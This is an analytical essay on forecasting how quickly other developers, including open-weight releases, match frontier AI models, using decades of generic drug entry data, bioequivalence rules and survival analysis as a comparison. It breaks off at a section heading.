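# Forecasting how fast frontier AI capabilities spread, using generic drug entry as a comparison

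## The forecasting question and the comparison with generic drugs

Capability diffusion in artificial intelligence is the spread of an ability from the first developer whose models have it to other developers, and eventually to models that anyone can download. Forecasting it means predicting the date when another developer will release a model as good as a given frontier model, meaning the most capable model available at some moment.

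A follower is a developer whose model reaches a level of capability that another developer reached first. The lag is the time between the first model at that level and the follower's. Some followers keep their models closed and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and modify these models.

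Open-weight models currently lag closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. For cybersecurity alone, Barry put the lag at 6–7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Both estimates compare public models. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the time between releases may not equal the true gap between labs.

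A lag is also different from a gap in scores. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes how, on a test with a maximum score, the leading model nears the top first, the follower gets there later, and eventually neither score moves much. The gap in scores can then close even though the follower is still just as many months behind.

### Who wants the date

Security planners want such a forecast most urgently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that three days earlier the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption, which rests on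 different mathematics from the encryption it replaces. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the migration of their own systems forward from several years out to the first half of 2027 because "American labs are not the only research labs". Whether 2027 is early enough depends on when another lab's model can find the same weaknesses. The two companies are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret, so outsiders don't know what date to forecast from. That week's cryptography announcements prompted Raschka to work out his number.

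Withholding a dangerous model only delays others from obtaining its capabilities, so its value depends on how long the delay lasts. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates the delay for sophisticated adversaries, who obtain an adequate substitute at a random time T_S, from the delay for defenders, who are spread over many organisations and obtain one at T_D. If T_S comes first, withholding has delayed defenders for longer than attackers, although it may still be the better policy because it slows some harmful use. The developer could instead give chosen defenders an early copy, but they gain an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protection, at time D, before adversaries find a substitute and before the general release at time R, that is, if D < min(T_S, R). To estimate the probability of this, a planner needs the whole distribution of waiting times, not just the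 average lag.

Governments weighing a pause or a treaty need to know the catch-up time, which is how many months the leader could halt and still be ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes this from calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now. In the paper's model, the follower starts six months behind. Each month it advances through its own research and also closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap by absorbing knowledge developed at the frontier. A six-month calendar lag might not allow a six-month pause, because a follower that can use the leader's ideas and has a growing stock of chips may make the same progress faster than the leader did.

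There is also a dispute in Washington over whether to restrict open-weight models, a category that Chinese developers dominate. According to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026), Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang led an open letter against restrictions, and Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) argues that American policy staked the country's lead on frontier models and that the country may be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. How much ground it loses depends on how long a frontier model stays ahead of the open models.

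Investors have the same worry. De Palmas (2026) writes in *Could Open-Source AI Challenge the Valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic?* that they accepted very high valuations for AI companies on the assumption that a technical lead would become lasting pricing power. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one chief executive called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model shrank from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations over its sample. In the paper's model of the market, narrowing the gap by that much raises the share of customers who choose something other than a proprietary model from 19% to 39% and roughly doubles the competitive pressure on every proprietary seller.

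The event to forecast is a rival matching a model's capabilities, which may happen long before the rival takes any customers. According to *Anthropic* (2026), a PitchBook analyst's note for investors, benchmark leads have a "six- to 12-month half-life, but switching costs do ..." Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which customers have built so deeply into their testing pipelines and compliance procedures that a better or cheaper model does not displace it.

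### Forecasting from past cases

One way to forecast such a date is to list the rivals, estimate their chips and talent, and imagine the steps each must take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people who plan from this inside view are systematically too optimistic, and that they would do better to take an outside view and look at how similar ventures turned out. Reference class forecasting turns that advice into a procedure. The forecaster collects the outcomes of past cases that resemble the new one (the reference class), uses the spread of those outcomes as a starting estimate, and adjusts it for known differences.

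Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, recounts a study in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had completed such work in the past, they answered one day before the deadline. Their past experience would have given them a more accurate forecast, but they did not use it.

The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg extended the method to large public works, and Britain became the first European country to require it for the cost estimates of new government transport projects. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method. Most comparisons with conventional estimating favour it, including one that used 420 completed buildings in Turkey. A study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to switch, perhaps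 because estimates there were already good. Some critics attribute overruns more to complexity and honest error than to optimism. Others object that using past outcomes to correct estimates does not explain what caused those outcomes.

The weak point of this method is the choice of reference class. Cantarelli and colleagues cite average cost overruns of 40% for rail projects and 157% for Olympic Games. If a city budgets $1 billion for a railway line for its Olympics, the line should cost about $1.4 billion as a rail project but about $2.6 billion as part of an Olympics, and the method does not settle which class to use. A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but usually holds fewer past cases, while a broad class usually holds more cases that resemble it less. One study in the review used four classes for a single construction project, from construction projects in general down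 to the finishing of offices.

AI forecasters face the same choice in a severe form. The closest reference class is the record of past AI lags, which covers only a few years in a field that keeps changing. Generic drugs offer decades of data on hundreds of products, but they resemble AI much less closely. In *This is why we can't have nice things*, benn suggests that a frontier model is like a big-budget film, since it costs a great deal to make and earns a fortune for about a month. Dubach, in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, prefers a comparison with the steel industry, where small mills took over the cheapest products first. Each analogy implies different expectations about timing and prices, so a forecaster who adopts the first one that comes to mind has also chosen the answer. Collins, in *The outside view*, reports a 2012 study of private equity decisions in which a proper reference class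 did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. The drug comparison combines the two approaches, since it draws on many cases but relies on a single analogy to apply them to AI.

### How generic drugs reach the market

A company that discovers a medicine usually patents it. A US patent generally lasts 20 years from the filing of the application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pharmaceutical Patent Disputes* (2025), and during that time nobody else may make or sell the invention without permission. The company must still put the drug through clinical trials and win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell it as a brand drug, and this takes up part of the 20 years. A generic is a copy of the brand drug with the same active ingredient.

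Drugs did not always face generic competition after their patents expired. Until 1984, the maker of a generic version of a newer drug generally had to repeat many of the original trials, because the brand company's data were trade secrets. Grabowski, Kyle and colleagues (2011), in *Evolving Brand-Name And Generic Drug Competition May Warrant A Revision*, cite an estimate that only 35% of the best-selling drugs whose patents had ended faced a generic competitor in 1983. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 extended to newer drugs an abbreviated application that the FDA had created for older ones. The generic maker relies on the brand company's evidence that the drug is safe and effective, and has to show only that its product is bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs the same ingredient at the same rate and to the same extent. In return, Congress gave brand companies patent extensions of up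 to five years to make up for some of the time lost in testing and review. A drug with a wholly new active ingredient also gets five years free of generic competition, whatever its patents.

The Act also rewards generic makers for challenging patents. A generic maker that thinks a patent is invalid, or that its copy does not infringe it, can say so in its application as early as four years after the FDA approved a new drug. If the brand company sues within 45 days, the FDA generally cannot approve the copy for 30 months unless the court decides sooner. Lawsuits are expensive, and a firm that invalidated a patent would otherwise have to share the market with many other generics at thin margins. So the law gives the first challenger 180 days as the only approved independent generic. Hemphill and Sampat (2025), in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, call this a "bounty",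 worth hundreds of millions of dollars for a best-selling drug. The challenger can keep the 180 days even if it settles the lawsuit.

When the first generic's 180-day exclusivity ends, other generics can enter, usually several of them, and prices drop sharply (Aitken, Berndt and colleagues, 2018, *The Regulation of Prescription Drug Competition and Market Responses*). The exclusivity can also delay competition, because the 180 days begin only when the challenger starts selling. Some settlements with the brand company delay that launch, and all later generics then have to wait. *Marketing of First Generic Drugs Approved by U.S. FDA* (Chahal, Patel and Shimer, 2021) found that of 204 first generics with this exclusivity, only half were on sale six months after approval.

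Once a generic is on sale, users switch fast. Laws in nearly every state allow or require pharmacists to fill a prescription with the generic, and generics now account for 90% of prescriptions dispensed in the United States. In the drug data, adoption therefore comes soon after arrival, but PitchBook's account of AI customers gives no reason to expect the same for AI models.

### The comparison and its premises

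The investor Tunguz (2026) has already made this comparison publicly in *Would You Buy Generic AI?*. He began with the retailer Costco's own-label ibuprofen, which is the same molecule as the brand Advil and costs 80% less. "AI has its generic drug moment," he wrote in March 2026. His example was DeepSeek V3, an open-weight Chinese model, which he said matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on most benchmarks at a 90% lower price. He argued that generics can enter the market after two decades in drugs, but within weeks in AI.

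He is more confident than his evidence warrants. To support his claim that the models match, he cites DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which dates from December 2024, before GPT-5.2 existed, and so cannot compare the two. The prices are real but depend on the seller. DeepSeek charged $0.14 for a million tokens of input (tokens are the fragments of text by which providers bill), against $1.75 for GPT-5.2. Together AI, an American company that hosts the same DeepSeek model, charged $1.25, a discount of less than 30%. The two decades are the length of a patent, but a drug is on the market for only part of that time. These problems don't refute the analogy, but it still needs to be tested.

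A test has to begin by fixing which event in one market corresponds to which in the other.

| Generic drugs | AI models |
|---|---|
| Launch of the brand drug | Release of the frontier model |
| Launch of the first generic | Release of the first follower model that equals it |
| Market exclusivity period: from brand launch to first generic | Time to match: from the frontier release to the first equal model |
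| Number of generic sellers | Number of followers whose models reach that level |
| Price of the generic | Price at fixed capability: the lowest price of any model at least as capable |

Some rows fit the comparison better than others. For example, the price at fixed capability can fall without any copying if the original developer releases a cheaper model.

Spelled out, the argument that drug records can help to forecast AI diffusion needs five premises:

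1. A follower's model that matches a frontier model is equivalent to it, as a generic is to its brand drug. For drugs a regulator rules on this before the copy goes on sale, whereas for models most people infer it from test scores.
2. Past waiting times predict future ones.
3. The number of copies follows the size of the market, so that a more lucrative original attracts more of them.
4. Copies drive prices down, and more copies drive them down further.
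5. The barriers to copying work alike in the two markets, although in one of them the chief barrier is a patent with an expiry date.

A security planner could ignore the premises about the number of copies and their prices, because a single dangerous copy is enough to pose a threat. An investor needs all the premises. Everyone needs the premise of equivalence, because knowing when a follower matches a benchmark score is of little use if its model still cannot do the same work, or the same damage, as the original.

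The premise about waiting times could be true of drugs and of AI separately, with past waits predicting future ones in each field, and the drug record could still be useless for forecasting AI. The first copy of a drug takes years to appear and the first copy of an AI model takes months, so the drug figures can't be applied directly to AI. At most a pattern could carry over, such as how widely the waits vary around their average or whether more valuable products are copied sooner. Whether even a pattern carries over depends on why copiers wait, so the premise about barriers matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests.

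## When a copy counts as equivalent to the original

Measuring how long a follower takes to catch up requires a rule for what counts as a match. Drug regulators have such a rule, and generic makers have had to satisfy it thousands of times.

### The test for a generic drug

*Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual bioequivalence study. Most studies enrol 24 to 36 people, generally healthy adults. Each volunteer takes one dose of each product in random order, with a break between doses long enough for the drug to leave the body, and so serves as their own comparison. The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) recommends 12 to 18 blood samples per person for each dose. An ANDA is the abbreviated application that generic makers file.

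The drug concentration in the samples, plotted over time, forms a curve that rises as the body absorbs the drug and falls as the body clears it. Analysts measure the peak concentration (Cmax), which indicates how fast the body absorbs the drug, and the area under the curve (AUC), which indicates how much it absorbs in total. For each measure, they divide the generic's average by the brand's, calculating the averages from logarithms because the factors that affect concentration tend to multiply rather than add. The generic passes if the 90% confidence interval of the ratio, roughly the range of values that fit the data, lies entirely between 80% and 125% for both measures.

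The limits come from a medical judgment that, for most drugs, a 20% difference in blood concentration is not clinically significant. One test checks that the generic delivers at least 80% of what the brand does, and a second checks that the brand delivers at least 80% of what the generic does. The second test sets the upper limit at 125%, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

Here is a calculation with invented numbers. For a study of 24 volunteers, the interval is

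exp(ln r ± 1.717 × s)

where r is the ratio, s is the standard error of its logarithm and 1.717 is the statistical multiplier for a study of that size. Generic A has a Cmax ratio of 95% with s = 0.05, which gives an interval of 87% to 104%. Its AUC ratio is 102% with s = 0.028, which gives 97% to 107%. Both intervals lie inside the limits, so A passes. Generic B has a Cmax ratio of 90% with s = 0.08. Its interval runs from 78% to 103%, so it fails, although its average is only 10% low. With about 60 volunteers the same ratio would give roughly 83% to 98%, and B would pass.

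B also shows why the FDA gave up an earlier rule that tested whether the two products differed significantly. Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that two products are the same, because the data may just be noisy. B's noisy data gave an interval that includes 100%, so the difference is not significant and B would have passed. A generic with more precise data and an interval of 93% to 97% would have failed.

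In practice, generics come much closer to the brand than the limits require. Davit and colleagues averaged 2,070 studies of generics approved from 1996 to 2007 and found a mean difference of 4.35% in Cmax and 3.56% in AUC. The average includes only studies that passed, and makers did not have to submit failed ones until July 2009. More reassuring evidence comes from an independent study, *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence of forty-two, randomly-selected, on-market generic products*, which retested 42 generics of 14 drugs against their brands. Every AUC interval passed, and 9.5% of the Cmax intervals narrowly missed. Some doctors still object to switching patients to generics for particular drugs. The American Academy of Neurology, for instance, opposes switching epilepsy patients without their doctor's approval.

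The FDA's rating allows pharmacists to substitute a generic, under rules that vary by state. According to Healio's *Generic drug substitution laws vary greatly across US* (2020), 19 states required pharmacists to substitute, while seven states and Washington, DC, required the patient's consent. Requiring substitution seems to matter little. In *State Laws and Generic Substitution in the Year After New Generic Competition*, 81.6% of 502,763 people who started on a drug received a generic, and generic use was slightly lower where the law required consent or notification.

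### Models have no active ingredient in common

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's rating. People say a follower has matched a frontier model when it reaches the same place on a combined index, the same score on one benchmark or the same rating in a user vote, or when its developer publishes a table comparing the two.

The FDA's *Orange Book Preface*, which introduces the agency's public list of approved drugs, limits equivalence to products with the identical active ingredient. Morphine and meperidine both treat pain, but the FDA does not rate one as a substitute for the other. Two models trained by different companies are more like morphine and meperidine than like a brand-name drug and its generic. A blood test can stand in for a full clinical trial because the same molecule at the same concentration should act the same way throughout the body, including in ways that nobody measured. There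 is no similar reason to infer that two models with the same coding score will match on a skill that nobody tested.

The closest counterpart to a generic drug is one open-weight model hosted by several companies. Even then, quality varies enough between hosts that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index of how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves.

### Public and private tests

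A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks shows how much the choice of test matters. Nine are public, so developers can see the questions, and eight are private. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 on 20 January 2025. Where o1-preview was the first closed model to reach a threshold and R1 was the first open-weight model to reach it, the analysts recorded a lag of 4.3 months and dated it to R1's release.

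The analysis covers about 110 data points. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. On both, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Restricting the analysis to Chinese open models made little difference to the results after mid-2024.

The analysts suspect that open-model developers leave test questions in their training data, tune their models to the tests, or both. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a less obvious way to raise benchmark scores. Leading American labs pay very large sums for training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, and followers buy the same environments later at a steep discount. If someone can build an environment that resembles a benchmark, followers can keep up on that benchmark, though the skill they gain may be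 real but narrow.

Other causes may account for part of the difference. The private benchmarks cover different subjects from the public ones, and all three that the analysts class as reasoning tests are private, so the effects of secrecy and difficulty are hard to separate. To avoid sending secret questions to Chinese developers, testers run the developers' models through outside hosts, some of which degrade the models. Some private tests are not fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and such access could make closed models appear to reach a given score sooner, which would lengthen the measured lag. Only six of the 17 benchmarks had one independent evaluator running every model under comparable conditions. The analysts think the lag on real work is longer than their private tests show, because closed labs see more real use and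 focus less on benchmarks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports an estimate close to the private figure from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In the comments, a reader asked how the open model Kimi K2.5 could produce a ten-month data point on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, if it was not ten months behind. The analysts replied that K2.5 had closed a gap that had been open for about ten months. Each data point therefore measures how long a gap lasted, which can be longer than the model's lag behind the frontier at its release.

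The same reader raised the problem of missing results. ARC-AGI-2's organisers had not published a score for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI had measured 46%, but its set-up gives different scores from the official one. It scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 63%, against an official figure of about 69%. The analysts agreed that an official score of 40% for V4 Pro would add two lags, one of about five months and one of eight to nine months. The measured lag keeps growing until someone tests an open model, which can make followers look slower than they are.

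Another commenter argued that some users don't need a match. An open model at last year's level may serve an experienced programmer who checks every change well enough.

### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) drew its evidence from Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. In Arena's ranking for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see, K3 scored 1,679 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old, scored 1,631.

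Other measures gave very different answers. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) used two indexes to calculate K3's lag at release, which is the time between the frontier first reaching K3's level and K3's release. The first, the Artificial Analysis index, gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The second, the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates one underlying ability from many benchmarks, adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The Epoch value for K3 was preliminary.

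| Measure | K3's result | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Arena vote on front-end code | First | None |
| Moonshot's own table of 35 tests | Ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, ahead of Fable 5 on 12 | 5 to 7 weeks, if K3 ranks between the two |
| Artificial Analysis index | Third, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
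| FrontierMath | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro | At least 7 months |

Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the problems on FrontierMath's hardest tier, while the best American models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a noticeable gap in user experience. The scores in its table are not all directly comparable. On several tests K3 ran in Moonshot's own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, while rivals ran in other harnesses. This may matter less than it seems, since on one coding test K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's harness and 67.3 with the official leaderboard's. Moonshot also took some rivals' scores from their makers' announcements and built three of the 35 tests itself. When Fable 5 refused a request,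 the older Opus 4.8 sometimes answered in its place. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 tests, one of them by 34.8 to 34.7.

The omissions matter more. As scaling01 notes, the table has no tests of long documents, cybersecurity, biology or serious mathematics. When the British and American government institutes tested K3's hacking skills, it achieved full code execution in none of 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A security planner who relied on Moonshot's table would have dated K3's match with the leading models far too early.

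The blogger thezvi objects in *On Kimi K3* that Axios declared the lead gone based on one user vote. He estimates that K3 is at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and suspects that it does better on benchmarks than in practice. That is plausible, but not every hidden test supports it. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 second on a fully private test of office work, with 1,543 points, close behind Fable 5 with 1,574.

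### Tests that go out of date

A fixed set of benchmarks also misleads over longer periods. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark is useful only for a particular era. Each is designed to distinguish the models of its day, but developers raise their scores until it no longer does, and attention moves to other benchmarks. They divide language model development into early scaling (2022 to 2024), reasoning (2024 to 2025) and agents (2025 to the present). For each era, they choose the defining benchmarks, scale the scores so that the best on each is 100, and average the results.

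According to the article, a frontier lab jumps ahead at the start of each era, and the others then work out how it did it. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up with o1-preview, which began the reasoning era. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The article concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era.

Three eras are not much evidence for that conclusion, and the choice of starting model affects the result. The authors start the agent era with Opus 4.5 because experts regard it as the first reliable agent, although OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on the authors' own tests. An open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so measured from that model, the lag fell well short of halving. The authors also count DeepSeek V3 as matching GPT-4o, though it scored 94.1 points to GPT-4o's 95.5, so they allow a margin without stating one.

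The trend Cloutier and colleagues report and the 17-benchmark analysis, in which the lag has grown since January 2025, appear to conflict because they measure different things. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long other models take to match an era's early leaders, while the leading labs continue to release better models. The 17-benchmark analysis tracks each successive score level on every benchmark and includes more private tests. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their scores. K3 may beat Fable 5 on their composite, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

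### What an equivalence rule for models would need

According to the FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a comparison normally relies on a criterion, a confidence interval for it and a limit fixed in advance. For models, the criterion would have to be based on a stated set of tasks. K3 might have counted as equivalent to Fable 5 for designing web pages on the day it came out, but it was clearly not equivalent for breaking into computer networks. The tasks would also need replacing as they become too easy for models.

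The margin should depend on what the comparison is for, as the 20% margin for drugs came from medical judgment. A generic has an upper limit as well as a lower one because too much of a drug can poison a patient. The margin for AI models can be one-sided, since a planner worried about a follower's model only needs to know that it is not much worse than the original. Even a one-sided comparison takes many tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two models each solve 70 of 100 tasks. If the results are independent, the 90% interval for the difference is about 11 percentage points either way, so identical scores would not establish equivalence within a margin of 10 points. With 500 tasks, the interval shrinks to about 5 points either way. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing their results task by task should narrow it further, as giving both pills to the same volunteers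 does.

The test questions should stay hidden from developers. Who runs the test may matter less than it seems, because generic drug makers run their own bioequivalence studies. They must use a method the regulator has approved and submit every study of the product, including the failures, whereas AI developers can publish only the results they like best.

Finally, a rule would have to fix the cost per task, which corresponds to the dose. The law compares a generic with its brand at the same dose, but a model can often raise its score by working longer. Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort, and thezvi suspects that it used far more text than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol do in similar tests. Even so, Artificial Analysis measured K3's cost at $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8.

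## How long a drug is sold before its first generic

Regulators must approve each generic before it goes on sale, so anyone can look up when a brand drug got its first equivalent copy. The market exclusivity period runs from the brand drug's launch to the launch of that first generic, and it has two parts. In the first, patents and data exclusivity keep copies off the market. Data exclusivity stops generic makers from relying on the brand company's trial results for some years. The second part is the delay after legal protection ends and before the first generic is launched.

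It is often unclear when a brand drug's protection ends, because the drug may have several patents with different expiry dates, and a generic maker that wins or settles a lawsuit can launch before the last of them expires. Some researchers measure the period by launch dates and others by approval dates, which can come months earlier. The time from approval to launch depends partly on incentives. For some drugs with little competition, the FDA grants the first generic a period of exclusivity, which its maker loses if it doesn't launch within 75 days of approval. RAPS (2025), a news service for regulatory specialists, reports that 106 of the 127 such generics approved between 2018 and 2022 met that deadline.

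### Counting waits that have not ended

Any study of waiting times has to deal with drugs that have no generic yet, which statisticians call censored cases. Such a drug's wait is at least as long as its time on the market so far, but its final length is unknown. An example with five invented drugs shows what goes wrong when a researcher ignores these cases.

Drug A was sold for 8 years before its first generic, drug B for 12 and drug C for 13, an average of 11 years. Drug D has been on sale for 10 years and drug E for 20, and neither has a generic. Counting D and E as if their generics arrived today raises the average to 12.6 years. Both averages are too low for the full set of five drugs, because D and E will have been sold for more than 10 and 20 years before any generic arrives, and E may never get one.

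The Kaplan-Meier method, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1958, uses D and E for as long as the researcher has watched them. Whenever a generic appears, the researcher counts the drugs still at risk, meaning those without a generic and still under observation, and works out what fraction of them remain uncopied. Multiplying these fractions together gives the curve:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

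S(t) is the estimated share of drugs that still have no generic t years after launch. At each date up to t when any drugs got their first generic, d is the number that did and n is the number at risk just before.

| Year | Drugs at risk | Drugs copied | Fraction remaining | Share still uncopied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 53% |
| 13 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 27% |

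Drug D is one of the five drugs at risk of getting a generic in year 8, but it drops out before year 12 because the researcher has watched it for only 10 years. The median wait is 13 years, when the share of drugs without a generic first falls to half or less. That share then stays at 27%, since drug E goes another seven years without one.

The fraction d/n estimates the hazard rate, which is the chance that a drug gets its first generic in the next short interval, given that it has none so far. In the example, the estimate is one in five in year 8, one in three in year 12, one in two in year 13, and zero in all other years. Five drugs are far too few for these estimates to be reliable. The method also assumes that censored drugs are as likely to get a first generic as other drugs of the same age, which would be wrong if D belonged to a newer generation with longer patents. AI data have the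 same weakness, because the newest frontier models are usually the censored ones.

### The Korean curves

*Market Exclusivity of the Originator Drugs in South Korea* (Son, 2021) applied these methods to 2,061 original medicines approved there from 2000 to 2013. Of these, 328 contained a new substance, which earns six years of data exclusivity. The curve for these 328 is flat for six years and then falls steeply, while the curve for the other 1,733 slopes down gently from the start. Fifteen years after approval, the medicines with a new substance were more likely than the others to have a generic.

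The steep fall after year six most likely comes from the law, because without a fixed period of protection, first copies were spread over many years. Tenni, Moir and colleagues (2022) reviewed 91 studies in *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* and concluded that stronger protection generally went with later availability.

Son's figures also show how censored cases can mislead.

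| Year of approval | Share with a generic | Median wait of those with a generic | Median time on the market of those without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 45% | 4.7 years | 17.0 years |
| 2005–2009 | 40% | 4.3 years | 12.3 years |
| 2010–2013 | 26% | 2.0 years | 7.3 years |

The more than twofold speedup in generic entry in the third column is unreliable, because a drug approved in 2012 had not been sold long enough to show a 12-year wait. Only its quickest copies could appear in the data. To account for this, Son fitted a proportional hazards model, which compares drugs of the same age and estimates the factor by which a trait raises or lowers the hazard. Across all the medicines, Son found no significant difference between the three periods. Injections had about half the hazard of medicines taken by mouth. When Son also allowed for price and for whether the manufacturer was Korean,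 the gap shrank to about 30%.

### The American average

The longest series of American figures comes from the economist Henry Grabowski and his co-authors, who have repeated the same calculation on sales data every few years. *Updated trends in US brand-name and generic drug competition* (Grabowski, Long and colleagues, 2016) covered 288 new drugs. *Continuing trends in U.S. brand-name and generic drug competition* (Grabowski, Long and colleagues, 2021) extended the sample to 356, all of which got their first generic between 1995 and 2019. Large sellers are drugs with sales above $250 million, in 2008 dollars, in the year before their first generic.

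| First generic arrived | Average exclusivity, all new drugs | Average exclusivity, large sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1996 | 13.5 years | 10.3 years |
| 2001–2002 | 13.6 years | 12.9 years |
| 2007–2008 | 12.2 years | 11.2 years |
| 2013–2014 | 13.6 years | 12.5 years |
| 2017–2019 | 14.1 years | 13.0 years |

The average wait for a first generic, across all drugs, has barely changed in 25 years. Waits also became more alike, with the standard deviation falling from 6.9 years for drugs first copied in 1995–1996 to 3.6 years, about a quarter of the average, for those first copied in 2009–2010.

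High-revenue drugs get generic competitors somewhat sooner. *Market Exclusivity Length for Drugs with New Generic or Biosimilar Competition, 2012-2018* (2020) used insurance claims for 264 conventional drugs. The median wait was 14.2 years for drugs with annual revenue of at least $500 million and 16.6 years for those with less than $75 million. This 2.4-year gap is small given the difference in revenue.

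All these averages leave out drugs that have no generic. Grabowski and his co-authors grouped drugs by the year the generic arrived, which avoids the problem in the Korean table, because a drug first copied in 2019 could have been on sale for six years or for thirty. But a drug that is never copied doesn't enter any group. The omission may be large. The appendix to Hemphill and Sampat's study lists 826 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2020, of which they could match only 341 to a first generic approval between 2000 and 2023. Many of the others were too new to have one. Still, their average of 13.0 years from brand approval to generic approval covers only about two-fifths of the drugs on their list.

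### Patent challenges

The average time before a drug's first generic has been stable, but patent challenges have become much more common and come much earlier. Only 9% of drugs that got their first generic in 1995 had faced a patent challenge, compared with 76% in 2014 and 81% in 2019. Among large sellers, the share rose from 25% in 1995 to 94% in 2014. The average time from launch to the first challenge fell from 18.7 years for drugs that got their first generic in 1995 to about six years by 2014.

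Grabowski, Brain and colleagues (2017), in *Pharmaceutical Patent Challenges*, trace the surge to rule changes. Until 1998, the FDA gave the 180-day exclusivity only to challengers that had won in court, and three applicants qualified in 14 years. A court then rejected that interpretation, and challengers could also qualify by settling or if the brand company did not sue. More than 60 applications qualified in the next five years. A 2003 law tied the exclusivity to the product instead of to each patent, so a first challenger that skipped some patents risked losing its share to a rival that challenged them. Firms began racing to file on the first permitted day, four years after the brand drug's approval.

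Grabowski and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which a patent challenge was associated with an exclusivity period about a year and a half shorter, other things being equal. But brand companies were meanwhile collecting more patents. Hemphill and Sampat found that the median number per drug rose from one for drugs approved in 1985–1987 to seven for those approved in 2012–2014. The average time from approval to the last patent's expiry rose from about 15 years for the earliest group to 18 for drugs approved in 2000–2002.

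Many of the added patents were weak. In lawsuits that reached a decision, brand companies won 92% of the time on patents covering the active ingredient and 32% of the time on the others. For drugs whose first generic was approved between 2000 and 2023, the last patent expired an average of 17.5 years after the brand drug's approval, but the first generic was approved after an average of 13.0 years. Extra patents delayed generics and patent challenges sped them up, so the average stayed between 12 and 14 years. A forecaster could have relied on that average for decades without knowing what kept it steady, and would have had no warning if either effect had weakened.

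### After protection ends

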